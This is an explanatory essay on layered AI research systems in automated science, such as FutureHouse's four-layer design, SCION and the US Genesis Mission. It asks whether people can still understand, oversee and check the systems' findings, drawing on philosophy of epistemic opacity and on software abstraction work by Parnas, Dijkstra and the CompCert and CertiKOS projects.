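# Layered AI systems in automated science and whether people can keep them intelligible

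## What it means to automate science and to keep it intelligible

Automated science is research in which machines do work that scientists used to do, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data and, in recent systems, writing the paper. Several groups now want to build it as a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of systems that does one kind of work and passes its results to the layer above without showing how it produced them. The bottom layer contains laboratory instruments and predictive models, such as a program that predicts the shape of a protein. Agents in the next layer use these tools. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps, calls tools and acts on what they return. An "AI scientist" above the agents takes a broad research question, forms hypotheses, passes them to the agents for testing and reports the findings. A person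 at the top sets the question. The research organisation FutureHouse, for example, describes four such layers.

Nobody in this arrangement needs to know how everything works, which is much of its appeal. But it also means that the person at the top could end up with findings that no human can explain, check, or trace back to a human decision.

### From simulations to AI scientists

Scientists handed their work to computers one part at a time. Computer simulations entered science in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). In the narrow sense, a simulation is a program that approximates a mathematical model's behaviour step by step, often because nobody can solve the model's equations exactly. Human mathematicians, including Katherine Johnson, still did computations for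 the first American space flights. By the lunar missions, less than a decade later, computers did most of that work, according to the Aeon essay *More-than-human science*. People still chose the models and interpreted the results.

Other programs drew conclusions of their own. DENDRAL, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts as the world's first expert system, combined formalised knowledge of chemistry with a search through possible answers. In the 1980s, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), programs rediscovered physical laws from data. But rediscovery is weaker evidence than it looks. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) points out that the builders of such programs know which law they hope to find and may steer towards it unknowingly, for example in how they represent the data.

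Adam, a "robot scientist" with a freezer, three incubators and three robotic arms, was the first fully automated machine to discover something new. Its builder, Ross King, recounts this history in a Robohub interview, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). In 2004 his group showed that a machine could carry out the separate steps of the scientific method, and in 2009 Adam completed the whole cycle. Adam studied yeast, which contains enzymes whose genes biologists had not identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, by Adam's developers, explains that it combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with a genetic database to propose genes that might encode these enzymes. Adam then ran growth experiments on the candidates, interpreted the results and started again. It could begin about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to figures in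 *Representation of research hypotheses*. King's team verified its discoveries by hand.

Adam was fairly easy to follow. Its hypotheses came from an explicit model, and *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* calls a complete record of every investigation "a natural by-product" of how robot scientists work. Adam was also narrow. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) observes that closed-loop machines of this sort work within a range of experiments and models set by human researchers. Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs and found that triclosan, a common toothpaste ingredient, may help against malaria. King himself says that Eve optimises a process and does not do pure science.

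Language models loosened those limits. By 2024 Musslick and colleagues could describe an agent that took a machine-learning study from idea through experiments to a finished manuscript, and then reviewed it, for an estimated 15 dollars of computing per article. Several other systems have since tried to automate the whole research cycle. The older machines had a built-in check, since Adam's yeast either grew as predicted or did not, and a theorem prover either accepts or rejects a proof. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says of the newer agents, "The capability transferred; the verification did not." Their results still need sorting. For example, one semi-autonomous screening of 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős flagged 212 candidate solutions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that, of the 200 that received a grade, 63 were correct and 13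 meaningful, most of those being rediscoveries.

### Using what one has not looked inside

Scientists routinely rely on work they cannot see. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, loads a table of patients into a statistics package, names the treatment and the outcome, and gets back an estimated effect, a standard error and a p-value. To produce these, the package turns her table into matrices and solves a system of equations with a routine that a programmer chose for speed and numerical stability. She has never read the code. She does need to know what the numbers mean and when they are valid. The usual standard error, for instance, assumes that the patients are independent of one another. But her conclusion would stand if the programmer swapped one sound routine for another.

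Computer scientists call this abstraction. The user of a component deals only with what it accepts, what it returns and under what conditions. The idea is older than computers. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of enormous mathematical tables among people who each needed to understand only one step. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on the scheme. The people doing Prony's sums could not follow the whole process, but as the blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* stresses, a master mathematician in charge could in principle check every step.

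A research stack may reverse that, leaving the person in charge knowing the least. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, grant that scientists have often let understanding slip. Most physicists could not derive the results their instruments depend on, and hardly anyone who uses a statistics package does the calculations by hand. But the know-how usually passed to specialists and toolmakers, whom others could question. AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. It can also take over the criticism through which people would have caught its mistakes. How far either happens will vary by layer. The manufacturer of a spectrometer in the stack can explain how it works, but there may be nobody who can explain a hypothesis that an agent produced.

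### Three demands in one word

"Intelligible" is a loose word that covers three demands people make of AI systems that do science. They want to understand a result, which means being able to explain why it holds and work out what follows from it. They want to oversee the work, so that someone can see what the systems are doing, steer or stop them, and answer for the decisions. And they want to check the result, using accepted methods to establish that it is correct. A system can meet any one of these demands and fail the other two.

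Mathematics is the clearest case. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had produced, many of them with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A proof can pass this check even if nobody understands the argument or watched or guided the search that led to it. Heidari and Mohseni write that a mathematician who goes through such a proof line by line may learn that the result holds without learning why.

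The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to verify by hand, and mathematicians argued over whether this counted as a proof. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI system may find a proof whose strategy no human has understood.

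People can also understand theories that have not been checked, as physicists do when they reason fluently with theories of quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed. A laboratory head who approves every experiment an agent proposes and can halt the robots at any moment has oversight, but may be unable to tell whether the analysis is right or why a compound works. Lithium has passed clinical trials and doctors control its use, but researchers do not fully understand how it works.

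Heidari and Mohseni name two of these conditions. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the scientific community accepts. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can explain, defend and contest. Verification has limits. Replication shows that a result is robust, and a formal proof shows that a formal statement follows, provided the statement captures what people meant and the checker is sound.

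### Epistemic opacity

Well before language models, Humphreys (2008) defined epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to person X at time t if X does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. What matters depends on the process; in a proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. The statistics package is opaque to the researcher who has never read its code, but she could read it next month. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. He argues that most computational science is essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

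The philosopher Manfred Stöckler objected, roughly, that simulations are opaque in practice but not in principle, because each step is simple arithmetic and a person with unlimited time and paper could work through all of them. Humphreys dismisses this as a "philosophical fantasy". Science is done by finite people on real machines, and a weather forecast is useful only if it arrives before the weather. Practical opacity is enough to cause trouble for a person who must decide this week whether to trust a result. But Humphreys notes that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that had needed a simulation.

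Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a weakness in the definition's phrase about elements that matter. If we divide a climate simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the model at each date, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek repaired the definition by tying opacity to justification, so that a computation is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. That version suits a research stack better because it allows one layer to be more opaque than another and does not treat a machine-checked proof as transparent merely because the answer is right.

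Humphreys also distinguished two ways computers could take part in science. In the *hybrid scenario*, machines do part of the work and people deal with the results, so the models and displays have to suit both the computer and the human reader. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of the work, and human cognitive abilities no longer limit how they represent the world. A stack with a person at the top is hybrid by definition, but it is close to automated if that person only types in a question. In both scenarios, people face the problem of how to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys calls this the anthropocentric predicament, and philosophers still dispute what follows from it.

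### Understanding as a skill

Even seeing every step would not be enough for understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks each molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

In *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Henk de Regt restates his influential answer that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. "Intelligible" has a narrower meaning here than the three demands above. It refers to the value that scientists place on the qualities of a theory that help them use it, so it depends on their skills as much as on the theory. One generation of physicists may find a theory unusable,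 while the next may use it easily.

Applying a theory takes skill. To explain a real hydrogen atom with quantum mechanics, a physicist has to build a model of the atom by choosing what to idealise and what to approximate, and no rule determines those choices. De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, give the example of a student who is asked why the planet is warming and correctly answers "because of the greenhouse effect". If the student cannot apply this answer to particular cases and see what follows, he knows the cause but does not understand the warming.

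De Regt proposes a test by which a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, repeats de Regt's example from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. If we picture a gas as a crowd of particles, we can see without calculating that heating it raises the pressure, because the particles move faster and strike the walls of the container harder and more often. Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. Because the test suits quantitative theories, other disciplines may need their own.

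De Regt's account of understanding may be too permissive. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the evidence without giving anyone understanding. This is a real danger where a language model can write a plausible story for any result, and it is a reason to keep the demand for checking separate from the demand for understanding.

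Applied to AI, the test distinguishes useful predictions from understood ones. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They say scientists would use it but would not be satisfied. In 2022 they put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in the same category, as a black box that might help people towards understanding but did not directly provide it. Finding the best battery material ever would not count as understanding either if chemists could not apply the principle behind it to other problems.

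A person can pass this test without following the computation, however. An astrophysicist cannot retrace the arithmetic in a simulated star, so the simulation is opaque to her by Humphreys's definition. But if she can picture how the star would evolve under a different assumption about its structure, de Regt and colleagues count the simulation as intelligible to her. She has a physical theory to think with, while the person at the top of a research stack may receive only an answer. When people can no longer see the lower layers, do they lose their understanding of the results, their oversight of the work, their ability to check it, all three, or none?

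## The layered systems that have been proposed and built

How much of a layered system a person can still follow depends on how its builders arrange the layers. Existing designs differ a good deal in this arrangement. Some are working software, and others are still diagrams.

### FutureHouse's four layers

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded in San Francisco in 2023, describes a layered design in *What is an AI Scientist?* At the top is a person with a broad goal, called "the Quest", such as working out how the human brain works or learning to deliver any gene to any cell in the body.

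The AI scientist works on the quest in a loop. It builds a world model, which is a running account of how the thing under study works, derives hypotheses from it, and revises it when new data come in. It delegates tasks to AI science assistants, language-model agents that each handle one kind of task, such as searching the literature or analysing gene activity in single cells. FutureHouse gives "search the literature for every example of X" as a typical instruction at this level. The assistants use AI tools, which include predictive models such as AlphaFold, software interfaces and laboratory experiments.

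A layered system should return a finished discovery. By White's definition, an AI scientist must produce experimental results, an analysis and a paper that could pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse says that no system, including its own, has fully met this standard, although it also says that its system Kosmos can do six months of research in a day.

Some of the proposed layers are already running. Robin, which FutureHouse researchers described in *Nature* in May 2026, combines two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, with a data-analysis agent, Finch. Finch can interpret laboratory results such as RNA sequencing data and propose follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

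People may also work in the bottom layer. In a March 2025 interview with Duoto, *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, Rodriques said that humans still designed and performed most of FutureHouse's experiments, and that he wanted to build "the cognition layer" on top of them. He thought robots' poor senses would make it hard for them to notice problems such as the broken gasket that once leached a chemical into cell cultures in his laboratory and spoiled the results.

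### One question, down through the layers and back

Suppose a doctor who studies a scarring disease of the kidney asks a four-layer stack which gene a drug should target to slow the scarring. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The AI scientist starts from the hypothesis that one type of cell makes most of the scar tissue and that an overactive gene in those cells drives it. It has a literature agent find every study that links a gene to kidney scarring, a data agent compare gene activity in diseased and healthy kidneys, and a protein agent check whether the suspect genes' proteins have a pocket where a drug molecule could bind. The agents then call their tools. The literature agent queries a database of papers, the data agent runs a statistical test on sequencing data, and the protein agent sends amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold.

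Each agent passes up less information than it receives. AlphaFold returns a position for every atom and a confidence score for each part of the protein, but the protein agent reports only "plausible pocket". The data agent reduces sequencing counts for 20,000 genes in each of 100,000 cells to a list of 40 genes. The literature agent summarizes 600 papers in two pages. Three genes appear in all the reports, so the AI scientist has a laboratory switch off each one in cultured kidney cells. Without gene B, the cells make 40% less scar protein. The AI scientist writes a paper that recommends gene B, and the doctor reads it.

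| What the doctor sees | What she does not see |
|---|---|
| A recommendation and the argument for it | The hypotheses that the AI scientist dropped, and why |
| Two pages of literature with citations | The search terms, and the papers the agent could not open |
| A chart of 40 overactive genes | Which cells the data agent threw out before the comparison |
| A picture of a protein with a pocket | AlphaFold's low confidence in that part of the protein |
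| A 40% fall in scar protein | How many times the laboratory repeated the experiment, and which runs failed |

Any entry in the right-hand column could overturn the recommendation. The AI company Anthropic lists some real traps of this kind for agents that work with biological databases. The doctor would still get a tidy list of genes if an agent fell into any of them: treating partial genomes as complete, accidentally mixing records from two collections, or missing relevant records because the descriptive fields are inconsistent.

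Details hidden from the user can still be recoverable, however. In Claude Science, a coordinating agent draws on more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors and can start other agents. Anthropic says every output carries an auditable history of how the system made it. With this record, the doctor could look up how many cells the data agent discarded, but she would need a reason to look and enough knowledge of bioinformatics to tell whether the number was too high.

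### Designs for laboratories, facilities and archives

An early proposal, Yager's *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024), had no fixed order of layers. It described an artificial extension of a researcher's mind, made of a swarm of agents that would run instruments, explore data, or read the literature and suggest ideas. The researcher would give fairly vague commands, and the agents would settle most matters among themselves and bring back only the most important decisions and outputs. An automated experiment that a person now starts and watches would become one more module that other agents start and watch.

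Yager called these ideas highly speculative and left open how the agents should organise themselves. The filter between the swarm and the researcher matters a lot, because if the agents judge which decisions are important, the researcher cannot overrule one that the agents wrongly considered minor.

Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, began with a practical nuisance. A search for a new material may involve more than ten facilities, including synthesis laboratories and supercomputing centres, and take months of coordination by hand. The group, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, drew up an architecture with six layers:

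- a human interface, where scientists plan, watch and intervene;
- an intelligence service layer, with agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results;
- workflow orchestration, which schedules the work;
- coordination and communication, which carries messages between agents and sites and checks who is allowed to do what;
- resource and data management, which moves data and records where they came from;
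- infrastructure abstraction, which gives very different computers, robots and instruments a common interface.

A scientist enters the aim of a campaign and the details of the experimental process. Planning agents review the literature and design experiments, and execution agents at the various sites make samples, measure them and run simulations. The results go into a shared knowledge base, where another agent uses them to adjust the strategy. The scientist follows progress on a dashboard and does not see which site did what unless she checks.

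The design allows for a person who intervenes at every step ("in the loop") or one who rarely intervenes ("on the loop"). Less intervention makes the system harder to verify. Shin and colleagues note that people can verify a fixed workflow with reasonable effort, but that verification becomes undecidable once a system can rewrite its own workflow and goals, meaning that no general procedure could determine in advance whether it will behave correctly. Their architecture is a blueprint, and they place most of today's scientific workflows at the fixed end of this range.

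SCION, by contrast, is software that its makers have tested. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCION's central agent as a "meta-harness", which coordinates many harnesses, each connecting a model or tool to one task. It has three layers. The planning layer turns a scientist's aim into a Research Execution Plan, which sets out the stages, the tools each stage needs, when to check results and what to do if something fails. The execution layer carries out the plan with specialised agents. The memory layer keeps results, failures and their provenance for later use.

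The scientist's view depends on a coordinator in the execution layer, which keeps a deliberately clean record of the goal, the main decisions and the approved summaries. Specialist agents read, reason and compute in their own sessions, which also contain their false starts, and return "compressed evidence, decisions, and artifacts". Login checks and set-up messages stay with the coordinator. Traces of failed attempts go into an audit archive that agents do not routinely consult.

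Zheng and colleagues report that SCION did better than earlier research agents in tests on scientific reading, idea generation, molecule design and antibody screening. In their design, people pose the questions, set limits on risk and step in when a line of work needs scientific judgement, including judgement of how far to trust a model. But judging a model requires the sort of detail that the coordinator has removed from view.

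*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for Earth science agents that analyse climate archives and similar data, with the human at the end of the process. The lowest two layers hold the data, the middle three hold the tools and computing infrastructure, and the top two hold the checks. The agent works across nearly all of them, sending calls down to the tools and getting back observations it can verify.

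For example, a researcher might ask how much warmer a region's land surface will become, averaged over many climate models. The agent finds the data and calls a few small, validated operations to load, regrid and average them. If the agent writes its own code, a checker inspects it before it runs and rejects errors such as an average that ignores the smaller size of grid cells near the poles. Reviewing agents built on different language models then criticise the method. The system produces a figure and a record of the data versions, code and tool calls behind it. Routine steps run unsupervised, but a person must approve costly or irreversible actions and the release of the final result. Most of the components exist, but as of August 2026 Kuznetsov and colleagues knew of no standard, institutionally governed connection between agents and the main climate archives.

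### A national programme and a team of 950 agents

The Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025, is an attempt to do this for a whole country. According to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the plan is to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the department's national laboratories, with the goal of doubling scientific productivity within ten years. Agents would work in closed loops, formulating hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting the results and proposing the next step, in fields from materials to nuclear security.

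The Department of Energy is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and wants a broader network of them, according to Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. Darío Gil, the undersecretary who leads the department's Genesis Mission, envisions an "Internet of Science". He has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. Technology companies have put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

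Genesis includes so many projects that it is better thought of as a collection of stacks, and what each one hides will vary. It also changes who directs the work. In the kidney example, the doctor who asks the question also reads the answer. Jeannot argues that the priorities of Genesis come more from national security and industrial competition than from the scientific community, while researchers supervise and validate the work. If so, the people who choose the goal may be unable to judge the result.

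Anthropic's system for molecular biology is much smaller and has already made a discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces a new laboratory where agents built on Claude, the company's language model, explore DNA data and generate hypotheses for testing at the bench. The company says its scientists gave "only high-level direction" for this discovery.

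In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had the agents survey reverse transcriptases and the DNA around them across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them as tools. One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists also first noticed as an odd repeat. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

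Software for such surveys usually sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. Until now, human experts have searched the results for them. The session transcripts show that in this case Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA itself.

The system had 950 agents and took 21 hours, according to company figures reported in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026). Human scientists test the agents' reports in the laboratory, so people again work at both ends of the stack. The article also reports biologists' complaints that Anthropic oversold the result. The enzyme was already known, and one biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. Anthropic's description of the human role is also not entirely settled, because the company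 wants agents to collaborate with people "in every step of the process", which is much more than high-level direction.

### Abstraction or a sequence of steps

Some of the things people call layers do not hide anything safely. In a plain sequence, one program cleans the data, another analyses them and another draws the chart. Shin and colleagues write such a pipeline as M₁ ∘ M₂ ∘ … ∘ Mₙ, where each M is a program that passes its output to the next. They contrast it with a hierarchy, M_mgr(M₁, …, Mₙ), in which a manager assigns work to the other programs and supervises them. The kidney stack is a hierarchy, because the AI scientist chooses which assistant to call and can call it again if the answer looks wrong.

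Arranging components in a hierarchy does not by itself make them abstractions. The statistics package was a true abstraction because the researcher's conclusion would still hold if a different routine were used. A layer in a stack can be tested the same way, by replacing it. If the layer above needs information about how the replacement works, the original was only a step in the process and not an abstraction.

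By this test, the lower layers of these designs do best. Shin and colleagues' lowest layer could pass, since a simulation should give the same answer on any computer that meets the specification. In FutureHouse's stack, AlphaFold comes fairly close, because it takes a sequence and returns a structure with a measure of confidence. The literature agent above it does not come close. It may get a request for "every example of X", but nothing in its reply guarantees that it found them all, so a careful user has to ask how it searched.

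Yager's exocortex would let a laboratory replace any agent, provided somebody writes a wrapper that handles the expected messages. But a number in a correctly formatted message could still mean something different to the agent that receives it. Yager gives the example of an instrument that reports temperature in kelvin and a simulation that uses an abstract temperature without units. The two temperatures are closely related, but usually nobody knows the exact conversion.

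SCION hides a great deal, mostly by summarising. The agent leaves out whatever it judges unimportant on each occasion, so the user cannot learn a fixed rule for what is omitted, as they could with a true abstraction. SCION does check intermediate results against domain rules and the requirements of its tools, which gives the scientist something firmer to rely on. Its memory layer is a service that the other two layers use, so the three layers are closer to separate components than to levels of a stack.

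The Earth-science design comes nearest to abstraction, because Kuznetsov and colleagues want data to come with its conditions of use. A free-running climate simulation and a reanalysis, which blends a model with real observations, look identical once a program has loaded them, but only the reanalysis is meant to match the weather on a given date. In one of the group's test runs, a pipeline subtracted a reanalysis from a model's future projection and treated the difference as climate change, although part of it was the model's bias. The design would therefore give each data set a label that an agent can read, stating what kind of data it is and what it may be compared with, but most of this work remains to be done.

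Anthropic's agents made their discovery by ignoring the layer of categories that a standard pipeline uses to summarize DNA. Those categories leave out details, including the repeats. A tidier system whose upper layers had access only to the categories would probably have missed the discovery.

### Will the layers last?

All of these designs assume that agents will keep using separate tools, but some people expect general models to make many of the tools unnecessary. They can appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, had repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' own knowledge of chess, Go or speech. A chemistry program also encodes human knowledge, so on this view a strong enough model will write its own simulations,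 or reason about molecules well enough not to need them.

*Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), a blog post from June, argues the opposite. Its author builds chemistry simulation software at Rowan and admits to being biased. According to the post, a current model can usually work out how to simulate a drug molecule bound to a protein, but it first has to decide whether to add missing hydrogen atoms, which approximation of the forces to use, how long to let the system settle and how many times to repeat the run. A good tool comes with sensible defaults for these choices, which saves considerable effort in a project with dozens of simulations.

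Cost could keep tools in use even if models became far better at chemistry. Claude can already predict NMR shifts, the signals chemists use to work out a molecule's structure, about as accurately as some widely used commercial software. The post's author would still rather give Claude a small dedicated program for this, because it is faster, cheaper to run and easier to improve with new data.

Tools can also expose an agent's errors. An agent may conclude that a molecule fits into a protein's pocket, and a docking program, which tests the fit in three dimensions, can show that the molecule is too big. This seems to me the strongest argument for giving agents tools, because even a more intelligent agent would need an independent check.

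The limited evidence so far favours tools. White told Duoto that access to calculators or chemistry software made a language model's answers much better. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a test in which agents analysed the water balance of river basins. The same models solved about 5% of the tasks correctly at the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they could use only a catalogue of validated tools. However, the test had only seven tasks and required answers to match the experts' reference bit for bit, so some sound code would presumably fail.

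According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, specialised models can design and rank proteins, but experts generally spend days or weeks orchestrating the process. A general model can take over some of this work from the experts, while the specialised models still design and rank the proteins.

The two sides are also less opposed than they sound. Sutton's lesson is an argument against building in human knowledge by hand, and AlphaFold learned most of what it does from data. A model that writes its own simulator still has a tool layer, but no human wrote the tool. According to the Rowan post, one advantage of tools is that scientists can read an agent's calls as a log of its decisions, because they already know what each tool is for. A chemist who sees a familiar calculation in the log can tell roughly what the agent was trying to find out, but she could not do that with a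 program that the agent wrote itself and nobody else has used.

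## When a lower layer can safely be ignored

Almost no programmer reads machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. A programmer writes a line such as "total = price + tax", and a compiler, the program that translates it, selects the instructions, assigns each number a place in the processor, and may drop or reorder steps to save time. Two compilers can turn the same line into quite different instructions. Programmers can ignore all this because the language's definition fixes what the line must do, and because compilers rarely get it wrong. A research stack also lets people ignore its lower layers, but few of its layers come with such a definition.

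### Hiding a decision

Software engineers had to learn to divide a program so that people could ignore parts of it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small program that builds an index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every "circular shift" of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

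The first design follows a flowchart. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifts, another alphabetises them and another prints the result. They all rely on the same format in memory, with characters packed four to a machine word, so storing the characters unpacked would mean changing every module. In the second design, a single module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line ten. Only the storage module uses the packing scheme, so it is the only one that would have to change.

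Parnas used the term information hiding for his criterion that each module should hide a design decision from all the others. This mainly benefits human readers. He pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs, because they differ in how people divide the work and read the code. To understand the printing module in the first design, a programmer has to know something about the modules that run before it. Parnas thought people could understand the second design one module at a time, though he admitted this was a subjective judgement.

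He also found that he had made a mistake in his second design by revealing too much in its interface. The interface fixed the order of the shifts, which no user needed, and so ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

Layered research systems mostly divide work by workflow step, with one agent for reading, another for data and another for proteins. This division does not determine which details each agent can safely hide. An indexing program can change how it stores characters without changing the index it produces, but if a data agent changes which cells it discards, it may recommend a different gene.

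### Levels that people can forget

*The Structure of the "THE"-Multiprogramming System* (Dijkstra, 1968) describes an operating system that Dijkstra's group of six in Eindhoven built as a strict series of levels. The lowest level shared the processor among the running programs and handled clock interrupts. The next managed storage, moving blocks of data between fast core memory and a slower magnetic drum. Further levels handled the operator's console and devices such as printers, and users' programs ran above those. Programmers working above the lowest level did not have to think about how many processors the machine had.

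The group tested each level thoroughly before adding the next. When they reached storage, the clock was still interrupting constantly, but it mattered so little that one tester forgot it existed. When the connection to the drum later broke down for a while, the group kept testing the higher levels with as much data as core memory could hold, because nothing in those levels referred to the drum. Dijkstra later wrote in *Structure of an extendable operating system* that each new layer was easier to add than the last, because the environment beneath it was closer to the ideal machine the designers wanted.

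The tester could ignore the clock because the group had already dealt with it. Dijkstra argued that nobody can test a general-purpose machine on every possible case, so the tester has to know its internal structure to choose the relevant cases, and the designer has to keep that structure simple enough that there are few of them. If his group had made the processor react directly to any sequence of clock and drum signals, there would have been far too many relevant states to test.

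A user can ignore a layer if someone else has looked inside it. Looking inside is difficult in a research stack because the language model in each agent has no internal structure that its builders designed for testing.

### What a specification has to cover

*Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between shallow and deep specifications. A type is a shallow specification. It may require a function to take and return a whole number, which prevents a programmer from passing it a date but leaves open which number comes back. Adding conditions helps, but may not be enough. Suppose we require a factorial function to be correct whenever it returns an answer. A function that loops forever meets this requirement, because it never returns a wrong answer. A programmer who calls the function still has to read its code to know whether her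 own program will finish.

A deep specification captures everything a user could want to know about a component's behaviour. Gu and colleagues test for this with implementation independence, which requires any program to behave the same way with either of two implementations that meet the same deep specification. This is an exact version of the replacement test that the statistics package passed.

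A deep specification also has to restrict the programs that use the layer. Gu and colleagues give the example of an operating system that keeps waiting tasks in queues. In memory, each queue is a chain of records joined by pointers, but the specification can describe it as a list. The description stays true only if no program bypasses the layer and alters the pointers, so programs above the layer may not use the lower interface directly. An agent that can edit the data files its own tools rely on would break this condition.

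The reasoning that lets people ignore lower layers is short. Let S₁ be the specification of layer 1 and S₂ that of layer 2, and suppose that

1. layer 1 meets S₁, and
2. layer 2 meets S₂ whenever the layer beneath it meets S₁.

Then layer 2, running on layer 1, meets S₂, and its user needs to know only S₂. A third layer that relies only on S₂ can be added in the same way, and its user can ignore both of the others. Gu and colleagues write a layer as (L₁, M, L₂), where L₁ is the interface below, L₂ is the interface above and M is the code that builds one from the other. The layer is correct if, for every program P,

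M(P) on L₁ ⊑ P on L₂.

When M carries out P using the lower interface, P does only what the upper interface allows. If another layer (L₂, N, L₃) is added on top, the two combine into (L₁, M ∘ N, L₃), which no longer includes L₂.

Both premises have to hold without exception. If layer 1 meets S₁ only most of the time, the conclusion does not follow, and the user of layer 2 has to ask how often layer 1 fails and what happens when it does.

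### Layers with proofs

For a few systems, people have proved the premises. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reports on CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the programming language C. CompCert comes with a proof, checked by computer, that compiling a program preserves its behaviour. Behaviour here means what an outsider could observe: whether the program finishes, runs forever or fails, and what inputs and outputs it exchanges along the way. If Comp(S) is the result of compiling source program S, the theorem is

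if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S does not go wrong, then C behaves exactly as S does.

"Going wrong" means attempting something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert can also refuse a program and report an error. Leroy notes that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The proof rules out a compiler that silently produces incorrect code.

CompCert is itself a stack that translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each with an exact mathematical meaning. Once every pass has a proof, proving the whole chain correct is trivial. Proving the individual passes was harder, and Leroy's group found that translations other compiler writers often considered obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove.

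For some optimisations, the project uses a separate checker instead of proving anything about the code that performs them. The checker compares the code's output with its input and rejects the output unless it can establish that the two match. Proving the checker correct gives as strong a guarantee as proving the translator correct, and the checker may be much simpler. This approach should appeal to anyone who builds layers from AI models because it requires no theory of how the model works, although somebody must be able to state exactly what a correct answer is.

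Gu and colleagues applied the same approach to operating systems in CertiKOS. Their most realistic kernel, the core of an operating system, has 37 layers. Each layer has a proof that it implements the interface above it using only the interface below. The kernel took less than one person-year to develop and can run a version of Linux as a guest.

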